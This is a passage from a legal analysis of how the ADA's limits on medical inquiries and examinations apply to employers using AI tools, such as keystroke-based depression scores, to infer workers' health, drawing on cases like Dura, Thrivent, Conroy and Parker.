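| Criminal records guidance, 2012 | Arrests and convictions in hiring | Rescinded October 2026 |

The three documents the EEOC rescinded in 2026 concern Title VII or harassment, and it has not announced any plan to rescind its 1995 and 2000 documents on health questions. These would also be harder to remove quietly than a fact sheet, because the commissioners approved the 2000 guidance by vote and the 1995 document is in effect "until rescinded or superseded". But the commission has rescinded three major documents in a year, so it clearly has the votes to rescind a fourth.

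### How much weight courts give the guidance

The judges in *Indergard* followed the EEOC's guidance closely, though it did not bind them. Under the Supreme Court decisions they cited, agency guidance deserves respect only as far as judges find it persuasive. This standard, called *Skidmore* deference after a 1944 case, depends on how thorough the agency was, how well it reasoned and whether its view has been consistent.

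The end of *Chevron* deference in 2024 therefore changed less for guidance than for regulations. The law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the EEOC's Title VII guidance has received only the weaker kind of deference since the 1970s. Regulations may keep some of their strength where Congress expressly told the agency to define a term, and Seyfarth cites a federal appeals court that put the EEOC's rules defining "disability" in that class. It is less clear whether this applies to "medical examination," which neither the statute nor the regulations define.

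The fact sheet is now a weak authority by these standards, because it was brief, it hedged its main points, and the agency withdrew it almost at once. A lawyer for Marco could still borrow its reasoning, but would do better to start with *Indergard* and the 2000 guidance, which explicitly mention heart rate.

If the EEOC rescinded the 2000 guidance, *Indergard* would still bind trial courts in the western states, and *Karraker* would still bind those in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Workers elsewhere would lose more protection than workers in those states.

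### Who will enforce the rule

The EEOC receives over 80,000 charges of discrimination a year and can pursue only some of them. Its previous enforcement plan included AI in hiring among its priorities. The *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), signed on 4 June, replaced that plan, and Brooks, DeGroff and Scroggins (2026), lawyers at Seyfarth, found no mention of AI in the new plan.

The new plan also commits the agency to stop suing over disparate impact, meaning neutral practices that harm one group more than another. The EEOC had already told its offices to close such investigations by the end of September 2025 and leave workers to sue on their own. A former Amazon delivery driver has challenged that policy in court, after the agency closed her charge that strict delivery quotas denied women bathroom breaks.

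This retreat affects the ADA's rules unevenly. A claim that software screens out disabled people closely resembles a disparate impact claim, so the EEOC may well decline to pursue it. The agency could still bring a case over an unlawful medical examination under its current policy, because an employer breaks that rule by requiring anyone to undergo one without good reason, whether or not the effects are unequal. The plan also gives priority to cases in which an employer challenges the commission's guidance in its defence, as the clerk's employer would if she relied on the EEOC's footnote about surreptitious inquiries.

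Private lawsuits are more likely. A worker must first file a charge with the EEOC and can sue once the agency issues a right-to-sue letter, as Indergard did after investigators found no substantial evidence for her claims. Seyfarth says the cost has made private lawyers reluctant to run large hiring cases, and that without the agency they would have to pay for the data analysis themselves.

### Whether the worker needs an injury

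In *Nawara v. Cook County* (2025), the Seventh Circuit decided what a worker without a disability can recover for an unlawful examination. After several angry confrontations with colleagues, jail officer John Nawara had to take a fitness-for-duty examination and sign releases for his medical records. He refused for months, and the sheriff moved him to unpaid leave. He then signed, passed the examination and went back to work.

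A jury found that the sheriff had broken the ADA but awarded no damages. The trial judge restored Nawara's seniority but refused him back pay because the statute bars it when an employer acts "for any reason other than discrimination". The appeals court reversed the refusal, holding that Congress had defined an unjustified examination as discrimination on the basis of disability, whether or not the worker has a disability. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in December 2025 (HR Dive, 2025).

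Nawara had lost months of pay, which the court could restore. The clerk has so far lost no pay, so Judge O'Scannlain's dissent in *Indergard* matters in her case. He cited four other appeals courts that require "something more than a mere violation" before a worker can sue. In the Fifth Circuit's *Armstrong v. Turner Industries*, a pipefitter had to answer improper health questions on an application form. The company rejected him for not disclosing a possible asbestos exposure, and the court held that he could not sue over the questions because they had not directly caused the rejection.

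The majority in *Indergard* refused to require direct causation under the rule for current employees. It noted that the Ninth Circuit had never adopted such a requirement and that an employee has more to lose than an applicant. Outside the Ninth Circuit, the clerk would probably need to show a lost promotion or real distress after finding out. She could also argue that exposure is itself the injury. That argument fits the purpose of the statute, but it is hard to reconcile with decisions that treat a violation alone as no injury.

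### Finding out about a hidden examination

Indergard, Nawara and the Karrakers all knew about their tests because someone had told them to attend. The ADA requires employers to explain what they collect in voluntary health programmes, but it does not require them to disclose an examination they run in secret. The clerk might learn of the software from a colleague or from a score quoted in a performance review. Littler's *EEOC Fact Sheet on Wearable Technologies Indicates Growing Concern over Employee Monitoring* reports that many states regulate monitoring, and she might live in one of them. But a notice that the firm logs keystrokes would not necessarily tell her that it scores them for depression.

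A clerk could also learn of the software by suing over something else, because the firm would then have to hand over relevant records. But she might not be able to add a claim about the software to that suit. Georgia-Pacific argued that Indergard could not add a claim about a medical examination in court because her original charge had not given notice of one. Indergard replied that the EEOC would have come across the evaluation in its investigation anyway, and the appeals court left the question open. A clerk who filed a charge about a missed promotion and learned of the software a year later would have to make the same argument with less to support it, because nobody reading her charge would have had a reason to look for an examination.

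EEOC commissioners can file charges without waiting for a worker to complain, and the agency can subpoena records, so it is far better placed than any single worker to discover undisclosed software. Its current plan lists commissioner charges and access to employers' information among its priorities, though the targets it names are mainly diversity programmes, preferences for foreign workers and religious discrimination.

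## Learning about health without asking: Bates v. Dura Automotive and EEOC v. Thrivent

A worker who discovers hidden software still has to persuade a court that the ADA covers it. Two appeals court decisions come closer to the clerk's position than *Karraker* or *Indergard*, because the employers learned about workers' health indirectly. In *Bates v. Dura Automotive*, the employer received filtered results from an outside firm. In *EEOC v. Thrivent*, the employer asked why a man had missed work and got his medical history in reply.

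### Drug tests at a window factory

Dura Automotive Systems made glass windows for cars, trucks and buses in Lawrenceburg, Tennessee. After reports of drug abuse, some property damage and a few accidents, it ordered urine tests for its more than 400 workers in May 2007 and hired a firm, Freedom From Self, to run them. The tests screened for twelve substances, including cocaine, marijuana, opiates and oxycodone. Some of the twelve are also found in prescription medicines.

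Under Dura's written policy, workers who tested positive could explain their prescriptions in confidence to a medical reviewer, who could change the result to negative. Dura disregarded those changes. It told the workers to take their medicines to Freedom From Self, where an employee reported to Dura only those whose packaging warned against operating machinery. The reported medicines included oxycodone, the antidepressant Cymbalta and the anxiety drug Xanax. Dura told the workers to stop taking them and dismissed those who tested positive again.

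A jury awarded the workers more than $870,000. The trial judge had decided for herself that the testing fell under the ADA's limits, and had asked the jury only whether business necessity justified it. In *Bates v. Dura Automotive Systems, Inc* (2014), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, ruled that a jury should have decided the first question too. (Velma Sue Bates, the worker who gave the case its name, should not be confused with the judge in the AARP case.)

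Four of the EEOC's seven factors favoured the workers, because health professionals had handled the tests and interpreted the results, using medical equipment in something like a clinic. But the judges wrote that "simple arithmetic does not carry the day". They gave most weight to whether the test was designed to reveal an impairment or a person's state of health, and thought a reasonable jury could decide that question either way.

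Some facts favored Dura. The urine test detected chemicals, not illnesses, and the company learned only the names of medicines with a warning label. Several were painkillers, which people take for many reasons. The EEOC, which joined the appeal to support the workers, argued at the hearing that a medicine's name can reveal an illness, as with a seizure medicine. The judges replied that nobody had produced evidence that this had happened at Dura. They thought a jury might even find that the company had used Freedom From Self to avoid learning about its workers' conditions.

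In the workers' favor, Dura had departed from its own policy and applied the new one unevenly. It called one man back to finish a project despite his positive test, then dismissed him after another positive test. Bates said the company had asked her directly about her medicines and fired her for not reporting them. A jury that believed her could find that Dura's safety explanation was a pretext. Regardless of Dura's intent, the workers could also win by showing that the names of such medicines typically reveal confidential health information.

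In October 2014 the EEOC asked the full Sixth Circuit to rehear the case because it thought the court should not have considered the employer's motives at all. Its *Brief of Amicus Curiae U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* argues that "designed" refers to what a test is structured to measure, so a test structured to disclose prescription medicines is medical even if the employer only wanted to prevent accidents. The agency pointed out that employers may defend a medical examination by showing business necessity, a defence the law uses where intent is not at issue. It also warned that an intent requirement would leave unprotected any health information that an employer obtained as a by-product.

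The EEOC's reading is simpler to apply, and the choice between the two readings matters for software. If a firm bought a productivity package that included a mood score it never wanted, the firm's lack of interest in the score would be irrelevant under the EEOC's reading but would be evidence for the jury under the Sixth Circuit's. That evidence would be weaker if the product's main purpose was plainly medical.

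### A vendor that reports only "risk"

Suppose the clerk's employer has a vendor run the typing software. The vendor holds the keystrokes and calculates how likely she is to be depressed, and her manager sees only a flag that reads "high risk". The employer would present this as protecting her privacy, much as Dura did.

The argument has some force in the Sixth Circuit. The trial judge had told the jury to treat everything Freedom From Self did as an act of Dura, and the appeals court rejected that instruction. The judges agreed that an employer cannot hire a third party to discriminate for it, but they would not let a jury assume that Dura wanted everything the outside firm had learned. By the same reasoning, the vendor's calculation would not automatically count against the clerk's employer. A jury would have to consider why the employer set things up this way and what her manager was likely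 to learn from the flag.

However, Freedom From Self began with a worker's medicines and passed on less than it knew, whereas the vendor begins with keystrokes, which reveal little about health on their own, and passes on a conclusion about health. Dura could truthfully say that it could not tell from a report of oxycodone what was wrong with someone. A firm whose manager knows that the product detects depression cannot say the same about the flag.

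A vaguer flag would be harder to classify. A product might combine typing, overtime and absences into a single "wellbeing risk" without naming any condition, so the manager would learn that something may be wrong with the clerk but not what. Judge Julia Smith Gibbons, who dissented in *Dura*, thought the majority had in effect limited the ban to tests that reveal a specific impairment. She would have covered any test designed to show that an employee is impaired at all. The statute's wording supports her, because it forbids inquiries as to "whether" an employee has a disability as well as inquiries about its "nature or severity". The ban on the first kind would add little if it applied only when the employer learned the diagnosis.

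Gibbons also noted that Dura dismissed some workers even after they brought doctors' notes saying that their medicines did not affect their work. She took this as compelling evidence that the company was looking for people with health conditions, not people who were unsafe around machines. A firm that left flagged clerks off its promotion list even if they typed well would invite the same conclusion.

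In the Sixth Circuit, a healthy clerk whom the vendor flags by mistake depends heavily on the limits on examinations and inquiries. In an earlier ruling in *Bates*, in 2010, the court held that only people with disabilities can sue over tests that screen out disabled workers, so that claim would fail unless she could show that her employer regarded her as disabled. The limits on examinations and inquiries do not require a disability, and the 2014 decision confirmed that workers without one can recover damages under them.

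### An email about an absence

Omni Resources, a staffing agency, placed Gary Messier with Thrivent Financial for Lutherans in Wisconsin as a temporary programmer. For almost four months he reliably told both firms when he would be away. On 1 November 2006 he did not come to work. His supervisor at Thrivent called the agency, and his account manager there emailed him: "We need to know what is going on." Late that afternoon Messier replied to both men that he had been in bed all day with a severe migraine, had suffered from migraines since a car crash in 1984, and was taking medication for them.

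Messier left a month later, apparently on bad terms. After three prospective employers checked his references and lost interest, he hired a company to call the supervisor and pose as a prospective employer. The supervisor told the caller that Messier "has medical conditions where he gets migraines". The EEOC sued Thrivent, alleging that it had violated the ADA's requirement to keep medical information confidential.

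That duty covers information from medical examinations and inquiries, so the case depended on whether the email was an inquiry. The trial judge thought it was not, because people miss work without notice for many reasons. On appeal the EEOC dropped the claim that the email was a medical inquiry and argued that the duty covers health information that comes out of *any* job-related inquiry. It relied on a dictionary that defines "inquiry" as "a request for information".

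The Seventh Circuit, which had decided *Karraker* seven years earlier, rejected this argument in *EEOC v. Thrivent Financial for Lutherans* (2012). The judges agreed that the email was a request for information, but they read the word "inquiries" in context. The provision's title is "Medical examinations and inquiries", and they took "medical" to describe both nouns. The rest of the provision concerns medical records, files and histories.

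They also took from earlier cases the condition that the employer "already knew something was wrong with the employee" before it asked. Messier's account manager did not know that Messier was ill. In one of the earlier cases, a junior hospital doctor told his superiors that he was in hospital, and one of them rang to find out why. He revealed that he had sickle-cell anaemia, and the court held that the call could be an inquiry. In another, after a man had taken weeks of sick leave, the US Postal Service told him to provide a medical certificate explaining his illness. According to the Center for HIV Law and Policy (2003), several colleagues later told him they knew he had HIV, and the court applied the ADA's confidentiality rule because the employer had inquired into his condition.

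### Health information that turns up unsought

In *Thrivent*, Messier explained his absence more fully than he had to, and the ADA did not stop his supervisor from telling strangers what he had written. That outcome is hard to reconcile with the EEOC's view that employers must keep confidential any medical information an employee volunteers.

The same could easily happen with AI. Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant that can search the company's messages why the clerk's reports are late, and it answers that she has told a colleague about her migraines. The manager knew of no illness, and reports are late for many reasons, so *Thrivent* suggests that he made no medical inquiry and that the ADA lets him repeat the answer. It would be different if he then asked the assistant how often she has migraines, because he would already know that something was wrong and would plainly be seeking medical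 information. The firm also couldn't claim that the first answer was unsought if it had set up the assistant to look for health reasons.

The weekly depression estimate is easier to distinguish from Messier's email, because the firm installed software whose only function is to estimate depression. The firm's lawyers would probably rely instead on the prior-knowledge condition and argue that the firm didn't suspect anyone of being depressed when it began scoring everyone.

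The prior-knowledge condition cannot apply to every inquiry. An employer that asked all its staff whether they had ever had depression would clearly violate the rule, even if it knew nothing about their health beforehand. The condition makes more sense for neutral questions, where prior knowledge shows that the employer wanted a medical answer. An employer's use of a depression model shows this without any prior knowledge.

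A 2023 decision also supports this reading. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Law firm gets in trouble for not keeping confidential information* (2024) describes a paralegal whose law firm required her to provide medical information, including whether she was vaccinated against Covid-19. According to Bloomberg Law, she alleged that the firm then gave this information to a news service without her consent. A federal judge in Pennsylvania held that she had adequately pleaded an "inquiry", though neither account mentions any suspicion that she was ill.

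### Five ways of learning about a worker's health

The cases and the guidance fit together better if one separates the ways in which an employer can find out about a worker's health.

| How the employer learns | The statute | The EEOC's guidance | The cases | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the worker | Restricts "inquiries of an employee" | Restricts questions likely to elicit information about a disability | *Thrivent*: a neutral question is not a medical inquiry when the employer knows of no illness | Mostly settled |
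| Asks somebody else | Unclear, because nobody asks the employee | Restricts questions to colleagues, relatives and doctors | *Dura*: an employer may not use a third party to get round the ADA, but may use one as a filter | Settled for direct questions, open for filtered answers |
| Tests the worker | Restricts medical examinations that the employer requires | Applies seven factors | *Karraker* and *Indergard*: medical. *Dura*: for a jury | Settled for clinical tests, disputed for others |
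| Observes the worker | Silent | Accepts that employers notice symptoms | *Doe v. Kohn Nast & Graf*: a secret search can be an inquiry | Settled for ordinary noticing, less so for searches |
| Infers from data held for another purpose | Silent | Does not address it directly | Only analogies | Open |

The EEOC's guidance on information from other people helps the clerk. In its example, Kim takes several weeks off after her mother's death. A rumour spreads that she was being treated for depression, and a colleague tells the manager that people say she is talking to herself and making threats. The manager sees Kim every day and has noticed no such behaviour, and none of the colleagues he speaks to confirms the story. The EEOC concludes that he may not question her about her health, because the information is unreliable. A score that is wrong three times in four is arguably no more reliable than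 that rumour, even if it looks more scientific.

The ADA's definition of an employer includes the employer's agents, and the EEOC gives agencies that run background checks as an example. A vendor that scores workers for an employer could fall within that definition, although *Dura* shows that what the vendor learns does not necessarily count as something the employer sought.

Observation has the fewest restrictions. In another of the EEOC's examples, a supervisor sees a crane operator become light-headed and struggle to catch his breath during a break. The EEOC raises no objection to the supervisor noticing this. The supervisor may ask whether the operator feels all right and, on hearing that this has happened before, may require a medical examination.

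Inference from stored data is hard to classify because it resembles several of these methods. The firm collects the data by observing the clerk, may pass the data to somebody else, and then analyses them with something that works much like a test.

### Whether inference is an inquiry

Workers can argue that "inquiry" often means an investigation. A public inquiry into a rail crash, for instance, examines wreckage and signal records as well as questioning witnesses. The ADA uses the word in a similar sense when it lets employers "make inquiries into the ability of an employee" to do the job.

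The best authority for this reading is *Doe v. Kohn Nast & Graf, P.C.* (1994), the case behind the EEOC's footnote on surreptitious inquiries. A colleague had secretly searched the office of a lawyer at the firm. The firm argued that the ban covered only medical tests and conversations with an employee's doctor. Judge Gawthrop disagreed, reasoning that it would have been unlawful for the colleague to ask the lawyer openly whether he had AIDS, and that searching in secret did not invalidate the claim.

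This reasoning fits the clerk's case well, since her manager could not lawfully ask how likely she is to be depressed. But it comes from one trial judge, who decided only that the lawyer's allegations, if proved, would amount to an improper inquiry. The Sixth Circuit gave the idea some support in *Dura* by quoting the EEOC's footnote to explain why employers may not use third parties to get around the ADA. That passage would still stand if the EEOC withdrew its guidance.

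The employer can respond by citing the EEOC's guidance, which defines a disability-related inquiry as "a question (or series of questions)". *Dura* strengthens this argument because the Sixth Circuit ordered the trial judge to tell the jury that the EEOC's definitions are "paramount" and that its examples merely illustrate them. A jury in Tennessee would therefore hear that an inquiry is a question before hearing that it might include monitoring someone's medication or searching a desk.

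The clerk's lawyers would say that the EEOC cannot have meant "question" literally given its examples, one of which involves a police department that relied on blood tests. This is a fair argument about what the agency intended, but it is weaker as a reading of the statute, since making "inquiries *of* an employee" most naturally means asking her something. The employer therefore has the better case on the words alone, and a judge who reads the provision as closely as the Seventh Circuit did in *Thrivent* could well look no further than the text.

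### Whether inference is an examination

The clerk has a stronger argument if she calls the software a medical examination, because the EEOC defines one as a test or procedure that seeks health information, and the definition does not mention questions. The only purpose of a model trained to predict scores on a depression questionnaire is to get health information. Dura avoided a ruling against it as a matter of law because it tested for chemicals, which are at most clues to an illness, but the clerk's employer could not use that defence.

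The employer would reply that she has not undergone anything, but that may not be enough. In its brief in *Dura*, the EEOC quoted the Supreme Court's observation that analysing urine can reveal whether an employee is "epileptic, pregnant, or diabetic". Suppose Dura had kept its workers' samples and, a month later, had a laboratory check them for diabetes. The workers would have done nothing more, and Dura would already have held the samples for another purpose. But the EEOC lists urine analysis to detect disease among its examples of medical examinations, and it is difficult to see why the age of the sample should matter. Much the same reasoning seems to apply to running a depression model on an old typing log.

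The analogy is imperfect, since the workers gave urine only because Dura ordered them to take a test, while the clerk types because typing is her job. Neither *Dura* nor *Thrivent* therefore resolves the difficulty over the word "require."

The employer can also use the comparison with an observant supervisor, arguing that if the law lets a manager guess from what he sees that someone is depressed, it should let a computer make the same guess.

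The ADA leaves ordinary observation alone partly because Congress was concerned with hidden disabilities, which the EEOC's guidance describes as "not apparent from observation". Ordinary observation exposes only what people can already see. But nobody in the room would notice the pauses between a clerk's keystrokes, and an employer analyses them to find what her manager cannot see.

The purpose of an observation and the observer's expertise also matter. If a firm hired a psychiatrist to sit in the office and record which clerks seemed depressed, it could not easily defend this as mere noticing. A health professional would be observing the clerks and interpreting the observations to detect an illness, so the EEOC's first three factors would all favour the clerks. The software has the same purpose, though it does not involve a health professional.

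This answer does not apply to every tool. A general assistant that mentions someone's migraines was not built to look for illness, and neither was a model that predicts sales and happens to give people with depression lower scores. The comparison with the manager who notices fits these tools much better. Workers would also have the most trouble with them under *Dura* and *Thrivent*, because *Dura* makes design the critical factor and *Thrivent* excuses an employer that was not seeking medical information.

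In 2018, Brown thought the gap was even wider, because neither the ADA nor the genetic information law addresses employers' ability to gather "aggregated health data" or other kinds of big data. She suggested that Congress could amend the ADA to limit the use of such data in employment decisions, or pass new laws against using it to discriminate.

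## Checking everyone: Conroy v. New York and the business necessity test

If a court decides that the clerk's weekly depression estimate is an inquiry or a medical examination, her employer can still defend it by showing business necessity, though the employer carries the burden of proof. Most cases on this defence concern an employer that doubted one worker's fitness. Software that scores a whole office raises the harder question of when an employer may check people it has no reason to doubt.

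### What the employer must know beforehand

In its 2000 guidance, the EEOC says an employer generally meets the test when it "has a reasonable belief, based on objective evidence" that a medical condition will either impair the worker's ability to do the essential parts of the job or make the worker a "direct threat." The regulation that Brown quotes defines a direct threat as a significant risk of substantial harm, to the worker or to others, that no reasonable accommodation can eliminate or reduce. The employer must judge that risk for the individual, using current medical knowledge or the best objective evidence available.

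Two EEOC examples show how this works. In one, a tax auditor completes a third fewer audits than her colleagues for two months and makes many mistakes. When her supervisor asks about her work, she says her lupus medication makes her lethargic. The supervisor may then ask medical questions, such as how long the side effects should last. In the other, a produce clerk tells her supervisor that she is HIV-positive, and the employer worries because she works with knives. The employer may not ask anything more, because the store makes staff wear gloves and the chance of transmission is virtually nil.

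The produce clerk's employer knows her diagnosis for certain but still has no right to ask about it, because it does not affect her work. If the typing clerk did her job well, even a perfectly accurate depression estimate would leave her employer in much the same position. The EEOC also says that an employer must have its evidence, or be able to get it, before it asks about a worker's health or requires a medical exam, and may not rely on general assumptions.

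### A diagnosis after sick leave

The leading decision on checking a whole group concerns New York's prisons. The state's Department of Correctional Services usually required a medical certificate from staff who had been off sick for four days or more, and could require one after any absence from anyone it suspected of abusing sick leave. The certificate had to include a brief general diagnosis. Belinda Fountain, a corrections officer with asthma and severe lung disease, challenged that requirement, though the case is named after another plaintiff, Deborah Conroy.

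The department argued that a general diagnosis was too vague to count as an inquiry about disability. Under its own memorandum, "under my care" was not enough but "treated for a minor foot injury" was. Writing for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, Judge Pooler (2003) rejected the argument in *Conroy v. New York State Department of Correctional Services*. She wrote that even a general diagnosis "may tend to reveal a disability" and may expose people to their employer's stereotypes. The trial judge's example was a note saying that someone had received chemotherapy.

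The department also quoted the EEOC's statement that a diagnosis does not by itself establish a disability. Pooler pointed out that the department had left out the next sentence, where the EEOC says that some conditions, such as HIV infection, are inherently limiting. She added that the ADA also forbids discrimination based on a disability that an employer wrongly believes a worker has.

This part of *Conroy* would help a worker whose employer sees only a vague label such as "wellbeing risk", because in the Second Circuit a broad category can trigger the ADA's limits if it tends to reveal a disability.

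### Justifying a check on a whole group

Fountain had won in the trial court, but the appeals court sent the business necessity question back because neither side had offered enough evidence. Pooler set out what the department would have to prove. The necessity must be "vital to the business", such as keeping the workplace safe or cutting down on egregious absenteeism, and an inquiry that is merely convenient or beneficial fails. The inquiry must also genuinely serve that necessity and be no broader or more intrusive than necessary. It must be reasonably effective, but it need not be the only method available.

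An employer that checks a group must also have good reasons for choosing that group. It does not have to suspect each member, and some members may turn out to pose no risk. Courts should give the employer some deference on whom to include. But the employer cannot simply repeat reasons that other courts have accepted, and must show that its own policy achieves something. Judge Pooler wanted evidence on whether a certificate with a diagnosis worked better than one without.

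She also worried that supervisors had so much discretion in deciding who was an attendance abuser that they could use the policy to target people with disabilities. Software that applies one threshold to everyone would solve this problem only if managers also had no discretion over what happened to the people it flagged.

The disability law blog post *NDNY Holds NY DOCS Sick-Leave Policy Unlawful* (2005) reports that the trial court ruled for the plaintiffs again in June 2005, holding that requiring a diagnosis after more than three days of sick leave was not a business necessity. Pooler had said that a prison might be able to justify a policy that other employers could not, because it needs secure and adequate staffing. An insurance office would find it harder to justify a weekly estimate of the health of staff who have not been absent.

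*Conroy* is still more generous to employers than the EEOC's guidance. The agency looks for evidence about the particular worker and allows routine examinations without it mainly where public safety is at risk. An employer that wanted to monitor a whole team would therefore prefer to argue under *Conroy*, and courts that follow it have accepted that the business necessity test can be applied to a group.

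### Bus drivers and everyone else

Judge Shira Scheindlin (2004) applied *Conroy* after a trial in *Transport Workers Union v. New York City Transit Authority*. The transit authority, which had over 47,000 employees, required unionised staff to state the nature of their illness when they called in sick and again on a form when they returned. After longer absences, a doctor had to add a diagnosis.

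The authority's first justification was that staff abused sick leave, and Scheindlin accepted that curbing abuse was vital. Paid sick leave cost more than $74 million a year. But the authority rejected only three to four thousand days a year as abusive, out of about 280,000 paid sick days in 2003. She thought the real figure was probably higher but still could not justify questioning everybody, especially since the authority already kept a list of people with suspicious records. She allowed the questions for people on that list.

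The judge was far more lenient about the second justification, safety. Supervisors reviewed the forms with no formal training in spotting dangerous conditions, and drivers could work for up to three days before handing the form in. She still upheld the policy for bus drivers, writing that if it made "even a small contribution" to reducing the risk from unfit drivers, it was "amply justified". She left other jobs to a second trial, where the question would be which ones were sensitive enough to justify the policy.

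Scheindlin also said the authority could ask everyone else for a doctor's certificate stating that they had been too ill to work and were now fit to return, without naming the illness or the treatment. An employer could likewise design software to report only whether someone could do the job.

### Exceptions for public safety and federal law

The EEOC allows routine medical examinations in jobs that affect public safety if employers tailor them narrowly to a specific concern. A fire department may test its firefighters' eyesight every two years and their hearts every year. A police department may not test all its officers for HIV, because the infection alone is unlikely to make an officer dangerous. Airlines may require pilots to report medicines that could impair their flying, but a fire department may not require staff who do only administrative work to report their medicines.

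Whether an employer may test a worker depends more on the job than on the condition. In the EEOC's examples, a city may frequently test a bus driver for alcohol after four months of rehabilitation for alcoholism. But an employer may not test a lawyer who returns to the office after six weeks of similar treatment unless it has evidence that the lawyer poses a direct threat.

Employers may also carry out examinations that another federal law requires or makes necessary. Interstate bus and truck drivers must have one at least every two years, and pilots, flight attendants, miners and workers exposed to toxic substances have their own rules. But an employer that adds an AI tool on its own initiative would normally have to justify it as a business necessity.

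In 2010 the trucking company Crete Carrier began sending drivers at risk of obstructive sleep apnoea, which interrupts breathing during sleep and causes daytime drowsiness, for a night in a sleep laboratory. Federal advisory committees had recommended testing some drivers, but the regulator had not required it. Crete tested every driver with a body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) of 35 or more. One driver, Robert Parker, refused, and the company stopped giving him work.

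Parker lost, although he had driven for five years without an accident, won an award as a top trainer, and held a valid federal medical certificate and a note from a physician assistant saying that he did not need the sleep study. Judge Benton (2016), in *Parker v. Crete Carrier Corporation*, wrote for the Eighth Circuit, which covers Nebraska and six other central states, that the ADA does not require employers to consider each worker's individual characteristics before requiring an examination. Untreated sleep apnoea raises the risk of a crash by 1.2 to 4.9 times, treatment reduces the danger, and only a sleep study can confirm the condition. None of Parker's evidence showed that he did not have sleep apnoea.

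### A camera that watches for drowsiness

Suppose a bus company fits each cab with a camera that tracks the driver's eyelids and head. If the system detects signs that the driver is falling asleep, it sounds an alarm and messages the dispatcher to arrange a break. The company could first argue that this is not a medical examination, since healthy people get tired too. However, the EEOC's withdrawn fact sheet on wearables listed eye trackers among devices that may conduct medical examinations.

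If the ADA's limits do apply, the company has a good defence. Safety is plainly vital, and the transit authority in Scheindlin's case had a legal duty not to let a driver operate a bus while fatigue or illness made it unsafe. The group is easy to define because it consists of the drivers. The camera also measures the danger itself as it arises, which a medical examination every two years cannot do.

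The company would still need evidence that the camera works, though how much is uncertain. Yale New Haven Hospital required doctors aged 70 and over to take eye and neuropsychological tests. The EEOC argued that the hospital's business necessity defence failed because the hospital conceded it could not prove the policy made patients safer. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Loses Bid for Quick Win on Yale's Testing of Older Doctors* (2022) reports that a Connecticut judge refused to let the agency seek an early ruling on that argument. A bus company would be wise to test its cameras on its own drivers, including those who wear glasses or have naturally droopy eyelids.

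The defence would also weaken as the company collected more data. An alarm and a message about a break are about as narrow as such a system can be. If the company kept months of footage and used it to estimate which drivers had sleep apnoea or depression, it would need a separate justification for each estimate. After *Parker*, it might have one for sleep apnoea, where a specific test can confirm the suspicion. Installing the same cameras above its accountants' desks would be much harder to defend, because an accountant who falls asleep at work endangers nobody.

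### Mood scores in an office

The clerk's employer would have trouble at almost every step. It might argue that depression lowers productivity and increases absence, so early warning would save money, but under *Conroy* a benefit to the business is not enough. Reducing egregious absenteeism can be a business necessity, but the firm can count absences without estimating anyone's mood, and Scheindlin did not let the transit authority question all its staff because a few abused their leave.

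It is also unclear whether the score would serve the purpose. The EEOC treats actual performance as the best measure of whether someone can do a job, and the firm already has a record of the clerk's work. A tool that flags about three healthy people for every one with depression adds little to that record and is much more intrusive.

A more serious argument would be that the firm wants to prevent suicides. The direct threat test covers harm to the worker herself, but most people with depression do not pose a significant risk of substantial harm, and a weekly probability does not show how much danger a particular person is in. If a colleague reported that the clerk had talked about killing herself, the firm would have evidence about her, and a court would probably let it act. A voluntary, confidential service would reach some of the other workers at risk without scoring anyone.

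If the firm scored only clerks whose work had clearly deteriorated, it might have reason to doubt that they could do the job. It would still have to explain why it ran secret software instead of asking them what was wrong, as Sally's supervisor did.

### Whether a score can justify an examination

An employer might instead use the software's score to justify sending the clerk to a psychiatrist, arguing that the score is the objective evidence the EEOC asks for. But if the score is itself an inquiry or an examination, the employer needed that evidence before it ran the software and cannot use the score to supply it afterwards.

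If a court decides that the score is neither a disability-related inquiry nor a medical examination, the argument is no longer circular. The ADA would not restrict the score, and the employer would lawfully hold it, like a supervisor's observations. The employer could then offer the score as grounds for an examination that the ADA does restrict, since nothing in the guidance says that such information must come from a person. The worker's remaining protection would be the requirement that the evidence be reliable.

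The EEOC's advice on information that other people give about a worker is the nearest guide. It suggests that employers consider the informant's relationship to the worker, the seriousness of the condition, how the informant learned of it, the informant's possible motives, and any other evidence. In one example, Bob tells his close friend Joe that he believes he has tuberculosis, and Joe tells their supervisor. The supervisor may then inquire further because Joe heard it from Bob, had no wish to betray him, and was reporting a disease that spreads by coughing.

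The depression estimate compares poorly. The vendor has never met the clerk and has a commercial interest in producing warnings. Its software received no information directly from her, and her work shows no sign of a problem.

Software can provide better evidence when it records failures at work. The EEOC describes Richard, a customer service representative whose callers complain that he keeps asking them to repeat themselves and reads their addresses back incorrectly. His employer may ask about his hearing or have it examined. Call-analysis software that found the same pattern across hundreds of recordings would arguably be more reliable than a handful of complaints, and a manager could check its findings by listening to the calls. A manager could also check footage of a driver's eyes closing at the wheel, but could not see depression by reviewing a keystroke log.

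A worker's own leave request can justify a medical inquiry. In *Gajda v. Manhattan and Bronx Surface Transit Operating Authority* (2005), a bus driver had to disclose HIV-related laboratory results after he applied for intermittent leave with a form, signed by his doctor, stating that his condition left him unable to do any kind of work. The Second Circuit held that the form gave his employer legitimate reasons to doubt his ability to work.

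An employer defending an AI score would rely most on *Parker*, because Benton accepted a statistical screen that was not very accurate as grounds for an examination. At a BMI cut-off of 33, the screen had a sensitivity of 76.9% and a specificity of 70.5%, so people with sleep apnoea were about 2.6 times as likely as others to exceed the cut-off. The depression model that Karlin and colleagues tested had a sensitivity and specificity of 72%, which gives almost the same ratio, so a court that looked only at accuracy would have little basis for accepting one and rejecting the other.

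The two cases differ in other ways. Crete's reasoning was not circular, because it did not need a new inquiry to learn Parker's BMI, which was over 35 at his most recent federally required medical examination. The condition it suspected makes truck drivers more likely to crash, whereas depression does not make a typist dangerous. Parker also offered no evidence against Crete's figures, but a clerk could challenge the vendor's figures with studies showing how much accuracy such models can lose on people they were not trained on. Her employer would then have to prove that its tool did better.

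## Two stricter federal models: genetic information and lie detectors

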